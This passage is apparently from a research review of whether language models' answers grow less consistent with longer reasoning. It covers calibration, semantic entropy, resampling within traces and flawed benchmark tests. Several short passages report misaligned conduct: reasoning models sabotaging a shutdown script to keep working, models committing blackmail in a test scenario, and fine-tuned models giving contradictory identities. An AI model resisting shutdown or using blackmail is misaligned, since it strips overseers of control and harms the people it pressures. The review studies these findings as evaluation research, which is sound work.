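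The table gives an invented example in which the model has a success rate of 0.6. Rounding error diverts 30 per cent of attempts early enough that the model reaches its answer afresh, with the same 0.6 chance of being right. The first results column shows the variance of the score between attempts with the same seed, averaged over many seeds.

| Inference | Same seed | New seed for each attempt |
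|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.24 |

With the same seed, rounding produces a variance of 0.24 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 0.12, which is half the variance found with new seeds. However, removing the rounding differences leaves the variance with new seeds at 0.24, because when rounding diverts an attempt, it replaces one random path with another that is just as likely to be right. The 0.12 therefore can't be read as rounding's share of the variation in an ordinary experiment.

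In a longer trace, rounding might divert almost every attempt. The variance with the same seed would then rise towards 0.24, while the variance with new seeds would stay at 0.24. Rounding error could therefore create a strong link between length and variation under greedy decoding or with fixed seeds, but it is unlikely to explain the trend in "Hot Mess", where the language models sampled at random. Small changes in probability could still add up over thousands of tokens and favour some answers. Comparing the two modes with new seeds would show whether this matters.

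Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision adds to the variation from random sampling, but their data may partly reflect the reuse of seeds. They sampled four answers to each MATH-500 problem and calculated average accuracy on six set-ups. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation across set-ups was 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. On AIME, with 64 answers per problem, it was lower in BF16 (0.37) than in FP32 (0.74).

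Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had exactly the same average accuracy on AIME in FP32 on all six set-ups. That would be very unlikely unless each set-up used the same random draws. FP32 may therefore have reduced the spread by letting the set-ups repeat the same answers, which is the same-seed effect in the invented example. Using different seeds on each set-up would show whether higher precision also makes ordinary random samples less varied.

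### What a flipped answer shows about the model

Under greedy decoding, rounding can change a token only if the model gives two tokens almost the same score. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Another gave both about 46.6 per cent, with "have" slightly ahead. Rounding changed which word was chosen, but the model already scored the two so closely that random sampling would have picked each on nearly half of attempts, whatever the hardware.

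If the two words lead to different final answers, the model's answer depends on a choice that could easily have been different. Deterministic inference would hide this by making the same choice every time, so a model could look consistent on a question where a slight change in wording would give a different answer.

With random sampling, a flip is weaker evidence because it shows only that both tokens were possible. Even if their probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent, a random draw that falls almost exactly on the boundary between them can give different tokens on two runs.

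A near-tie between two tokens under greedy decoding doesn't mean the model is evenly divided between two answers. Greedy decoding follows only one continuation from each token, and that continuation may be unusual. Sampling many continuations from each token would show whether the two usually lead to different answers or did so only that time.

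## Separating uncertainty, ambiguity and indifference from self-contradiction

A person who doesn't know how a coin will land can say "50 per cent heads" every time someone asks. If the only permitted answers are "heads" and "tails", the same person has to pick one, and the picks will probably vary. Most multiple-choice tests put language models in this position. Researchers who want to know whether varied answers amount to self-contradiction therefore need to either let the model express doubt or ask it questions that leave little room for doubt.

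### Asking for probabilities instead of a letter

Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini for a probability for each option on GPQA and MMLU, so that the models could express doubt. They told the models that only one option was correct and gave an example (0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1). A model that gave the same probabilities every time would have had an error-incoherence of zero, but error-incoherence still rose with reasoning length.

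The table compares this format with single-letter answers. It assumes a question with two options, A and B, and a model that picks the option to which it assigns the higher probability when it has to choose a letter.

| Probability given to option A | Brier variance of the probabilities | Chance that two letter answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every attempt | 0 | 0% |
| 52% and 48% in turn | 0.0008 | 50% |
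| 90% and 10% in turn | 0.32 | 50% |

When answers are letters, a model that stays near 50 per cent looks just as inconsistent as one that swings between 90 and 10 per cent. Using probabilities instead distinguishes the two, because the model that stays near 50 per cent has almost no variance.

The remaining variance in "Hot Mess" therefore came from changes in the probabilities themselves. The different example questions in the prompts may have caused some of those changes.

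It can also be reasonable for a model to state different probabilities on different attempts. *CALIBER* (2026), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, distinguishes confidence before reasoning from confidence afterwards. Before reasoning, the model estimates whether it can solve the question, and that estimate should be the same on every attempt. Afterwards, it estimates whether its particular answer is right, so it should be more confident if it found and checked a solution than if it ran out of ideas. The "Hot Mess" prompt elicited probabilities only after the reasoning. Eliciting them beforehand as well would show whether the model's initial estimate was consistent across attempts.

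### Grouping answers by meaning

A list of probabilities doesn't help when a model answers in its own words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy for such answers. Bao and colleagues used this measure to show that answers vary more on harder mathematics problems.

The researchers sample several answers to a question, and a smaller language model compares them in pairs. If each answer implies the other in the context of the question, the two go into the same group. The researchers then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate

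semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of all the answers with meaning c. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and outputs "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two versions of "Paris" together lowers it to 0.33 nats.

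Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also tested a simpler version of semantic entropy that uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead of their probabilities. This is the practical choice for reasoning models, because an answer's probability depends on the trace before it and it is impossible to sum over every possible trace.

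Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar but wrong one. Given a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary entropy. These figures are averages over 30 combinations of models and question sets. The models, which included Llama 2, were much weaker than current ones.

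Semantic entropy can be too strict when it groups answers by meaning. When a model sometimes gave a television service's launch date as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted two meanings, because the year alone doesn't imply the day. Semantic entropy also misses mistakes that a model makes every time. It doesn't show why the meanings differ, so a question with two reasonable readings can score the same as a question about an obscure fact.

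Even so, semantic entropy would suit the open-ended safety questions in "Hot Mess" better than distances between embeddings, which also register differences in wording.

### Comparing an answer's share with its accuracy

If a model's answers vary because it is appropriately uncertain, how often it gives each answer should match how likely that answer is to be right, a property called calibration. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), which is about combining votes from several respondents, gives an example of 20 questions, each with votes split 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent among four options. The votes are calibrated if the most popular option is right on 12 of the questions, the next on four, and the other two on two each.

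Calibration can distinguish models with the same outcome variance. Suppose three models each answer 100 two-option questions many times, and each splits its attempts 60 to 40 between the two options on every question. The table shows how they could still differ.

| Questions on which the more common answer is right | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52% | 60% |
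| 100 | 60% | 100% |
| 40 | 48% | 40% |

The model in the top row is calibrated. The model whose more common answer is always right seems able to answer correctly but often makes mistakes, so its variation looks more like unreliability than uncertainty. For the model in the bottom row, the more common answer is wrong more often than it is right.

Calibration alone can't rule out breakdown, though. If a model lost track of every question and picked one of four letters at random, it would still be perfectly calibrated, because each letter would make up 25 per cent of its answers and be right 25 per cent of the time.

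Making too few attempts can also make a model look overconfident. If a model is evenly divided between two answers and makes only five attempts, its more common answer will account for 69 per cent of them on average, although its true share is 50 per cent. Researchers can avoid this by using some attempts to find the most common answer and others to measure its share.

Studies of real models have found that agreement between attempts is only a rough guide to accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right, for twelve combinations of models and benchmarks. Every correlation was positive, but none exceeded 0.6. On GPQA, gpt-4.1 had the highest average agreement (0.89) and the lowest correlation (0.20). When nearly all of a model's agreement scores are high, they vary too little to predict which answers are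 right.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured the same relationship for agents, using expected calibration error. This score is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If 80 answers have 90 per cent confidence and 70 per cent accuracy, and another 20 have 60 per cent for both, the error is 0.16. The four models in the study, including GPT-5, had errors between 0.09 and 0.17. GPT-5's five attempts all agreed on 48 per cent of questions, and on those questions its answer was right 90.2 per cent of the time.

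In the same study, a majority vote among three attempts raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. If the agents had known the answers and made occasional independent slips, voting should have helped more. For example, voting would raise a model's accuracy from 80 to about 90 per cent if it had an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. The small gain suggests that the agents' usual answer was wrong on many questions.

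*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found a more extreme case. When small models answered hard science problems, voting among 64 attempts lowered accuracy on most of them, and the amount of agreement among the attempts didn't reliably show which problems to leave out.

Reasoning may even make wrong answers more uniform. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same model with and without a reasoning chain, at two sizes and on five benchmarks, and concluded that reasoning concentrates errors. Moving from one attempt to eight appeared to help three times as much without reasoning as with it. This need not conflict with "Hot Mess", because the comparison was between some reasoning and none. Answers could become more uniform when a model starts to reason and still vary more on the questions where it reasons longest.

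### How reasoning affects stated confidence

Researchers can also check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence using one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

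Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 73 per cent of the time and the ordinary Qwen2.5 model 72 per cent, but their calibration errors were 0.04 and 0.13 respectively. The ordinary model put more than 80 per cent of its answers in the two highest confidence bands. Yoon and colleagues also found that the reasoning models' calibration improved as their traces went on, and that it got worse when the parts in which the models explored alternatives and backtracked were removed.

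Results are less favourable when the same model reasons for longer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini low, medium and high reasoning budgets. On GPQA, raising the budget from low to high increased average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and reduced the calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error grew.

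The GPQA improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the models got better at judging their own answers. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models' stated confidence is often above 85 per cent even when their answers are wrong. If a model's stated confidence is always 90 per cent, its calibration error falls whenever its accuracy rises towards 90 per cent.

To remove the effect of accuracy, Mei and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. This confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini between the low and high levels and by 2 points for Claude.

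*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found a larger rise when Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in scientific statements. On statements from the UN's climate panel, the model's overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 per cent as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens on hard questions, far more than 384, so the trend might not continue at those lengths.

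Longer reasoning had the opposite effect in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), which tested tasks with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as the tasks got more complex, while those that reasoned briefly stayed confident but found a smaller share of the solutions. The effect of reasoning on confidence seems to depend on the task. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also warns that a model's stated confidence may reflect habits from training or the fluency of the preceding text.

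Overconfidence matters for "Hot Mess" because it can raise error-incoherence even if a model switches its favoured answer no more often. In the next table, a model chooses between two options. It favours the right one in 60 per cent of attempts and the wrong one in 40 per cent, however long it reasons. Longer reasoning only makes it more confident in whichever option it favours.

| Reasoning | Probability given to the favoured option | Error-incoherence, logarithmic | Error-incoherence, Brier |
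|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Long | 90% | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Overconfidence can't fully explain the trend in "Hot Mess". On GPQA, as reasoning got longer, models also departed from their most common answer more often, and error-incoherence rose even when they gave only a letter. But overconfidence could make the trend steeper when models give probabilities. This could be checked in the released data by grouping questions by reasoning length and comparing stated probabilities with accuracy in each group.

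### Questions with few innocent explanations

For their main experiment, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions on which a coherent model should have little reason to give conflicting answers, rather than measuring a model's doubt. They kept the questions short and clear to avoid ambiguity. To avoid indifference, they chose topics where the stakes are high or one answer is plainly better.

In one question, a user who has had four beers in two hours wants to hear that driving home is fine. Other questions are about what tools the model has, or what it would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. Because the model answers in its own words, it can also say every time that it is unsure or that the question is unclear, without contradicting itself.

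The researchers sampled 20 replies to each question. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read all 20 together and sorted them into groups. Two replies belong in different groups if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. The score is the entropy of the groups, calculated from the share of replies in each one.

These groups are broader than the ones used for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy could put "Don't drive" and "Don't drive, call a taxi" in separate groups because the first doesn't imply the second, but one person could sincerely say both.

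Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats. A question scores 0.20 if one reply out of 20 dissents, so an average of 0.06 could mean one dissenting reply on about 30 per cent of the questions, or an even split on about 9 per cent, with no dissent on the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 replies took the same position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on a narrow set of examples, such as code with hidden security flaws. Other researchers use such models to study how bad behaviour can spread from one topic to others. These models scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. When asked 20 times who it was, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 described itself the same way every time.

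The contrast shows that the test can detect contradictions when they are common. Some of the contradictions may come from lost ability, because the insecure-code model's score on school mathematics fell from 94 to 78 per cent. But lost ability isn't the only cause, since a model trained on harmless-looking facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography kept its mathematics score and still contradicted itself more than GPT-4.1.

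### Checks on the judge

The scores depend on how the judge groups the replies, so Graham and colleagues repeated the grouping with the replies in a different order. They compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The average was 0.90. Groupings by a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.85 against the main judge's. In each comparison, the two groupings agreed 92 per cent of the time on whether a set contained more than one position.

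The main judge also correctly sorted all 87 artificial sets of replies with known groups, including some where only one reply in 20 disagreed. Real replies are probably harder to sort, because the artificial contradictions were deliberate.

Both judges followed the same instructions, which told them that models are usually consistent and that they should not "manufacture contradictions". This makes a reported contradiction more believable, but may also have led the judges to miss subtle ones. The researchers accept that trade-off and say that a low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent.

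To check the results without a judge, the researchers grouped the replies by the similarity of their embeddings. This method found an average of 6.3 groups per set, compared with the judge's 1.5. It split 95 per cent of the sets that the judge split, but a method that finds so many groups would split most sets anyway. The comparison is more useful as a warning about the open-ended results in "Hot Mess", because embeddings can differ a lot between replies that don't contradict one another.

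Graham and colleagues also measured how much replies changed when they added an irrelevant detail to the prompt. They asked 20 short questions in three ways, for instance neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. They then divided the entropy into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within each wording + entropy due to the wording

If a model always said "yes" to the neutral version and "no" to the others, all the entropy would come from differences in wording. In the models that noticeably contradicted themselves, most of the entropy came from different answers to the same wording.

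### Why the study doesn't test reasoning length

The low scores of the leading models don't contradict the finding that answers vary more when reasoning is longer, because the models in this study did little or no reasoning. Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the same commercial models as in "Hot Mess", ran at low effort. The researchers switched reasoning off for all the other models that had it.

The researchers came closest to testing reasoning when they retrained three of the narrow models on examples that included more of it. The models' entropy fell by 0.16 to 0.33 nats. But the retraining changed what the models learned, and two of them also recovered much of their lost mathematical ability.

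The questions were also much easier than those in GPQA. A model that advises against drink-driving on every attempt may still give varied answers to a hard chemistry problem. The researchers themselves judged which questions were "clear-cut", and they acknowledge that their idea of a clear answer overlaps with what companies train their models to say, which could favour the commercial models.

The same 175 questions could still be useful for testing how reasoning length affects consistency. A researcher could run each model at low, medium and high effort, collect more than 20 replies per question to catch rare contradictions, and hide the reasoning from the judge. The scores start close to zero, so they have plenty of room to rise. If contradictions became common at high effort, ambiguity and indifference would be unlikely reasons. If they stayed rare, that would show only that long reasoning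 doesn't make models contradict themselves on clear questions.

### Adding a neutral option

On questions that do leave room for indifference, researchers can add an option for it. In a case described by Graham and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries. The models picked each country with a certain probability, which could look like a weak or unstable preference. Graham and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added one.

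At least some of the original variation may therefore have been indifference, with something trivial deciding which country the model named.

A model could also choose the neutral option because it was trained to avoid ranking human lives, whatever preferences affect its other choices. A further test could remove the neutral option and make one choice slightly better, for example by saving one more person. An agent that had been truly indifferent should then always choose the better option. Models don't reliably behave this way. Graham and colleagues report that Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found that models that preferred one option to another often failed to choose an improved version of it.

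Adding a "no preference" option to the question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 kept switching its answer, would help test whether the model is indifferent. If it then chose "no preference" every time, the switching would look like the result of a forced choice. If it divided its answers among all three options, indifference would be a much weaker explanation.

### Clarifying the instruction

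For ambiguity, the change is instead to rewrite the prompt so that it has only one reading. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working, which looked like self-preservation.

The prompt's instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown could conflict, and neither was given priority. As Graham and colleagues report, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt gave priority to allowing the shutdown. Without that clarification, the model had probably resolved the conflict differently in different attempts.

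Suppose a model sabotages the script in half of its attempts under the original prompt and in 2 per cent under the clarified one. The entropy of its behaviour falls from 0.69 to 0.10 nats. That fall alone doesn't prove the original variation came from ambiguity, because a firmer instruction could also suppress a real tendency to resist.

A second clarification in the opposite direction, stating that finishing the problems takes priority, would help separate these explanations. If the model then almost always kept working, its behaviour would follow whichever reading the prompt supplied. If its attempts were still split, something other than ambiguity would have to explain the split.

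Researchers could use the same method to test the objection that a model finds a larger number of defensible answers to a GPQA question when it reasons for longer. If a chemistry question doesn't name the solvent, an expert could write a version for each plausible solvent, along with the correct answer. The model would then attempt the original and each clarified version 30 times. If its answers varied more across longer attempts than shorter ones on the original but not on the clarified versions, the missing detail would be a likely cause.

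## Telling exploration from breakdown inside a reasoning trace

When a model gives different answers to a clear question, it may have tried different approaches, or it may have lost track of the task. Researchers often can't tell which from the final answers, so they have to look at how the model reached them.

### When varied behaviour is the best behaviour

One reader of "Hot Mess" objected that varied behaviour can be purposeful. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can exploit a player who picks each move at random with equal probability, yet that player's moves in any two games will differ two times out of three. The reader also applied the objection to searching for new ideas and to creative writing, where a model that always wrote the same thing would be almost useless.

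The objection is weaker for GPQA, where each question has one listed answer and there is no opponent. Choosing at random there only lowers accuracy. For example, the calibrated model was right in 52 per cent of single attempts, but would have been right 60 per cent of the time if it had always given its more common answer.

Varied attempts become useful when someone can check the results. Suppose exactly one of two methods will fix a bug, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it is the first. An agent that uses the first method in all ten attempts has a 60 per cent chance of fixing the bug. An agent that picks a method at random each time has a 99.9 per cent chance of using the right one at least once, and running the tests will show which attempt worked. If attempts are scored one at a time, as in "Hot Mess", the second agent looks inconsistent, although it is more likely to fix the bug.

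### Different routes and different answers

A model can also vary its method without varying its answer. Suppose it attempts a geometry problem 40 times, using algebra in 20 attempts and a diagram in the other 20. The right answer is 12. The table shows three possible results and splits the variance of the right-or-wrong score into variance between methods and variance within them.

| Answers with algebra | Answers with a diagram | Variance between methods | Variance within methods |
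|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | Always 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 12 | Always 14 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 12 in half, 14 in half | 12 in half, 14 in half | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the model explores but its final answers still agree, so the exploration adds nothing to outcome variance. In the second row, the model makes the same mistake whenever it uses a diagram, and its answer varies only because its choice of method varies. In the third row, the choice of method makes no difference, and the model makes a later error in half the attempts. Error-incoherence is 0.5 in both the second and third rows, so it can't distinguish a random choice of method from random slips.

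### When a test rejects a good solution

On SWE-bench, a correct solution can fail if the unit tests are too narrow. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The 138 problems weren't a random sample, so flaws may be rarer among the other 362.

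Suppose a user files a bug report asking for a program to reject negative prices. Three of the task's four tests check that it does. The fourth checks for the exact error message that the original programmer wrote, which isn't in the report. All 30 attempts reject negative prices, and 15 of them happen to use the expected message. By Hägele and colleagues' method, the task has a squared bias of 0.0625 and a variance of 0.0625, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The fourth test accounts for all of the error.

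The same flaw can produce almost any error-incoherence score. If none of the 30 attempts used the expected message, the score would be zero, as if the agent had made the same mistake every time. If 29 used it, the score would be 0.97.

Flawed tests could contribute to the rise in inconsistency with the number of actions if longer tasks allow more kinds of valid fix. They could also widen the gap between shorter and longer attempts at the same task, since an agent that takes few actions may make the obvious fix that the tests accept, while one that takes many may reorganise the code. The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorised the original fix could pass a flawed test every time and so look more consistent than it is.

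Recalculating the "Hot Mess" results without the flawed problems would show how much those problems affect them. For tasks where the results vary most, programmers could also read the code that failed and judge whether it solves the problem described.

### Resampling from a point within a trace

To find out when an answer is settled, a researcher can cut a trace at some point and have the model continue from there many times. The answer is already settled by the text before the cut if nearly all the continuations give the same one, and still open if their answers differ.

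Doing this with many traces for the same question splits the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance of the success rates between openings + average variance within openings

Suppose half of a model's openings lead to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent. The overall success rate is 60 per cent, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Each opening's success rate is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance between openings is 0.3², or 0.09. The variance within openings is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the good ones and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the poor ones, an average of 0.15. The choice of opening therefore accounts for three eighths of the total variance, and the rest comes from what happens after the opening.

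The split depends on where the researcher cuts the trace, as the next table shows for the same example.

| Where the trace is cut | Success rates of the continuations | Already decided | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| After the opening | 90% for half, 30% for half | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Just before the answer | 100% for three fifths, 0% for two fifths | 0.24 | 0 |

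If the early steps of a trace account for most of the variance in answers, the main source is probably the model's choice of method or its reading of the question. If the answer isn't determined until a calculation near the end, errors in that calculation are a more likely cause. Neither pattern is enough to show breakdown, because a poor opening may be a sensible method that doesn't suit the problem.

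Chance makes openings look more different than they are, as it does with different example questions in the prompt. On average, the measured variance between openings would be too high by 0.015 with ten continuations per opening and by 0.0015 with 100.

Many openings with two continuations each can also give a good estimate. The variance in success rate between openings equals the chance that both continuations succeed minus the square of the overall success rate. In the example, both succeed 81 per cent of the time after a good opening and 9 per cent of the time after a poor one. The average is 45 per cent, so the variance is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. The original ending of each trace can serve as one of the two continuations, so each trace needs only one more.

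### Where answers are decided

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled from every token of a text. They used GPT-3.5, an older model without reasoning training, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each token, they generated 30 continuations from every alternative with a probability of at least 5 per cent. This took about a million tokens per question.

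They then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the mix of final answers, and found at least one on 63 per cent of questions in a word puzzle, 43 per cent in MMLU, 27 per cent in a set of school mathematics problems and none in a simple coin-flip task. On most of the questions without a sudden change, the model favoured one answer throughout.

Three of their examples show how different these turning points can be. In the first, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model wrote the name Mia Sara, after which it almost always gave her as its answer. The model had been uncertain who the actress was, and writing that one name made it confident in a wrong answer.

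The second example is a physics question. The model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. For the first digit of that result, it assigned a probability of 54 per cent to 9 and 29 per cent to 8. This is closer to breakdown, because the model's answer contradicts its own working.

In the third example, the most likely answer to a math problem changed depending on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by", though neither looks like a decision about how to solve the problem.

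Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one right and one wrong trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that replaced it. They then compared the answers, using only replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence.

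Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model backtracked, changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. The model was often going to do the calculation anyway, so writing it down changed what the model could answer at that moment but not its final answer. To measure how much of an answer is already decided, researchers should therefore let the model finish its reasoning.

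One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model started by multiplying five digits by four, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. A model that starts this way must revise its first answer to get the problem right, so backtracking here would be a repair.

Bogdan and colleagues did not split the variance, and their one right and one wrong trace per problem are too few to estimate the variance between openings. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) have more suitable data in *Thought Branches*. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and picked eight prompts on which its decision varied, with an average of 46 per cent "yes". They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled once from every sentence. Anyone with the data could combine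 these continuations with the original endings to calculate the variance split at any point in the trace.

To find out which considerations swayed the model, the researchers grouped sentences with similar meanings and measured how much the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind. The chance fell sharply after sentences that described the candidate as overqualified, and often did after sentences about skills unrelated to the job. These effects were similar across traces.

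This gives some support to the solution-space objection's assumption that each attempt finds only some of the available arguments and gives them too much weight. The model seems to have reached different decisions partly because it mentioned different things about the same person. Its reasoning was still coherent, but an employer would have good reason to worry about its decisions. The model is small and the researchers chose prompts on which its decisions varied, so the result may not apply to stronger models on science questions.

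### Failed branches

Trying an approach and dropping it is normal exploration, as long as the model can carry on as if it had never tried it. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked the steps in abandoned branches as failed, though these steps aren't necessarily wrong.

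Feng and colleagues compared traces for the same question by subtracting the question's average from each measurement. Traces with a larger share of failed steps were less likely to be right, for all ten models and both sets of questions. This share predicted accuracy more consistently than length did. When they generated 64 attempts at each question and picked the one with the smallest share, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems was roughly 5 to 13 per cent higher than with a random pick. They describe this as causal evidence, but choosing between finished attempts doesn't change any of them, so the selection may just find the attempts in which the model struggled least.

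Their second experiment did change the traces. They took 240 traces that had ended in a wrong answer and cut each one off after a failed branch. The model then continued each trace eight times from the original text, eight times with a short summary replacing the failed branch, and eight times with the branch deleted. The table shows how often the continuations were right.

| Model | Failed branch | Branch kept | Summary only | Branch deleted |
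|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that approaches a model has given up continue to influence it. If so, exploring several branches that fail would make an attempt both longer and less reliable.

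The size of the effect is uncertain because every trace had ended in a wrong answer. The text of a wrong attempt is likely to be worse than average, so deleting almost any of it should help. In the earlier example with good and poor openings, 87.5 per cent of wrong attempts have a poor opening. Starting again instead of continuing from those attempts' openings raises the success rate from 37.5 to 60 per cent, without deleting a failed branch. A fairer test would choose traces without looking at their answers, and could compare deleting a failed branch with deleting an equally long passage that the model hadn't abandoned.

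### Inserting a mistake and watching what happens

Another possible sign of breakdown is that a model carries an early mistake into its answer. Natural mistakes are hard to find and differ between problems, so Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted their own. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, for example by altering a number or confidently asserting a wrong option, then deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

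The model could ignore the mistake and get the right answer, point it out and correct it, or carry it through to a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, which was not specially trained for reasoning.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Ignored | Corrected | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
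| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Mistakes spread more often on harder tasks, and this isn't explained by the different kinds of mistake used in the mathematics problems and the others. When Jia and Mu inserted the same five kinds of verbal mistake on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, each kind spread more often on the harder set, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Altered numbers spread in 64.5 per cent of cases on a hard arithmetic task, about 16 times as often as on the school problems. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. In a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mistakes spread less often and difficulty made less of a difference.

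These results suggest one way difficulty could make answers vary. Suppose a model makes a random slip in 20 per cent of its attempts, whatever the question. If these slips spread as often as the mistakes inserted into Gemma's reasoning, they would ruin 0.8 per cent of attempts at school mathematics but 8 per cent of attempts at the hard reasoning tasks. The model would be less consistent on hard questions even though it slipped no more often.

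The inserted mistake may not have caused all of the wrong answers. A model that got a hard question right once might get it wrong on the next attempt anyway, which is more likely on BIG-Bench Hard than on school mathematics. Making a harmless change at the same point, such as rewording the step, would show how often this happens. Jia and Mu offer some evidence that the mistakes mattered, since continuations with wrong answers reused more of the words from the inserted text.

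It is much easier to judge whether a mistake spread than how the model avoided spreading it. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the mistake had spread, and their labels matched the study's 96 per cent of the time. The distinction between ignoring and correcting a mistake was far less stable. When the mistake didn't spread, the AI judge classed between 4 and 89 per cent of continuations as ignoring it, depending on the wording of its instructions.

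A model may also respond differently to inserted mistakes than to its own. Macar and colleagues tested models in a scenario that tempts them to commit blackmail, and found that inserting handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on what the models did. When they instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with a similar meaning, the effects were much larger and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A model may ignore an inserted mistake because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, so the high share of ignored mistakes in school mathematics doesn't prove that Gemma would recover as well from its own mistakes.

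### "Wait", hedging and repetition

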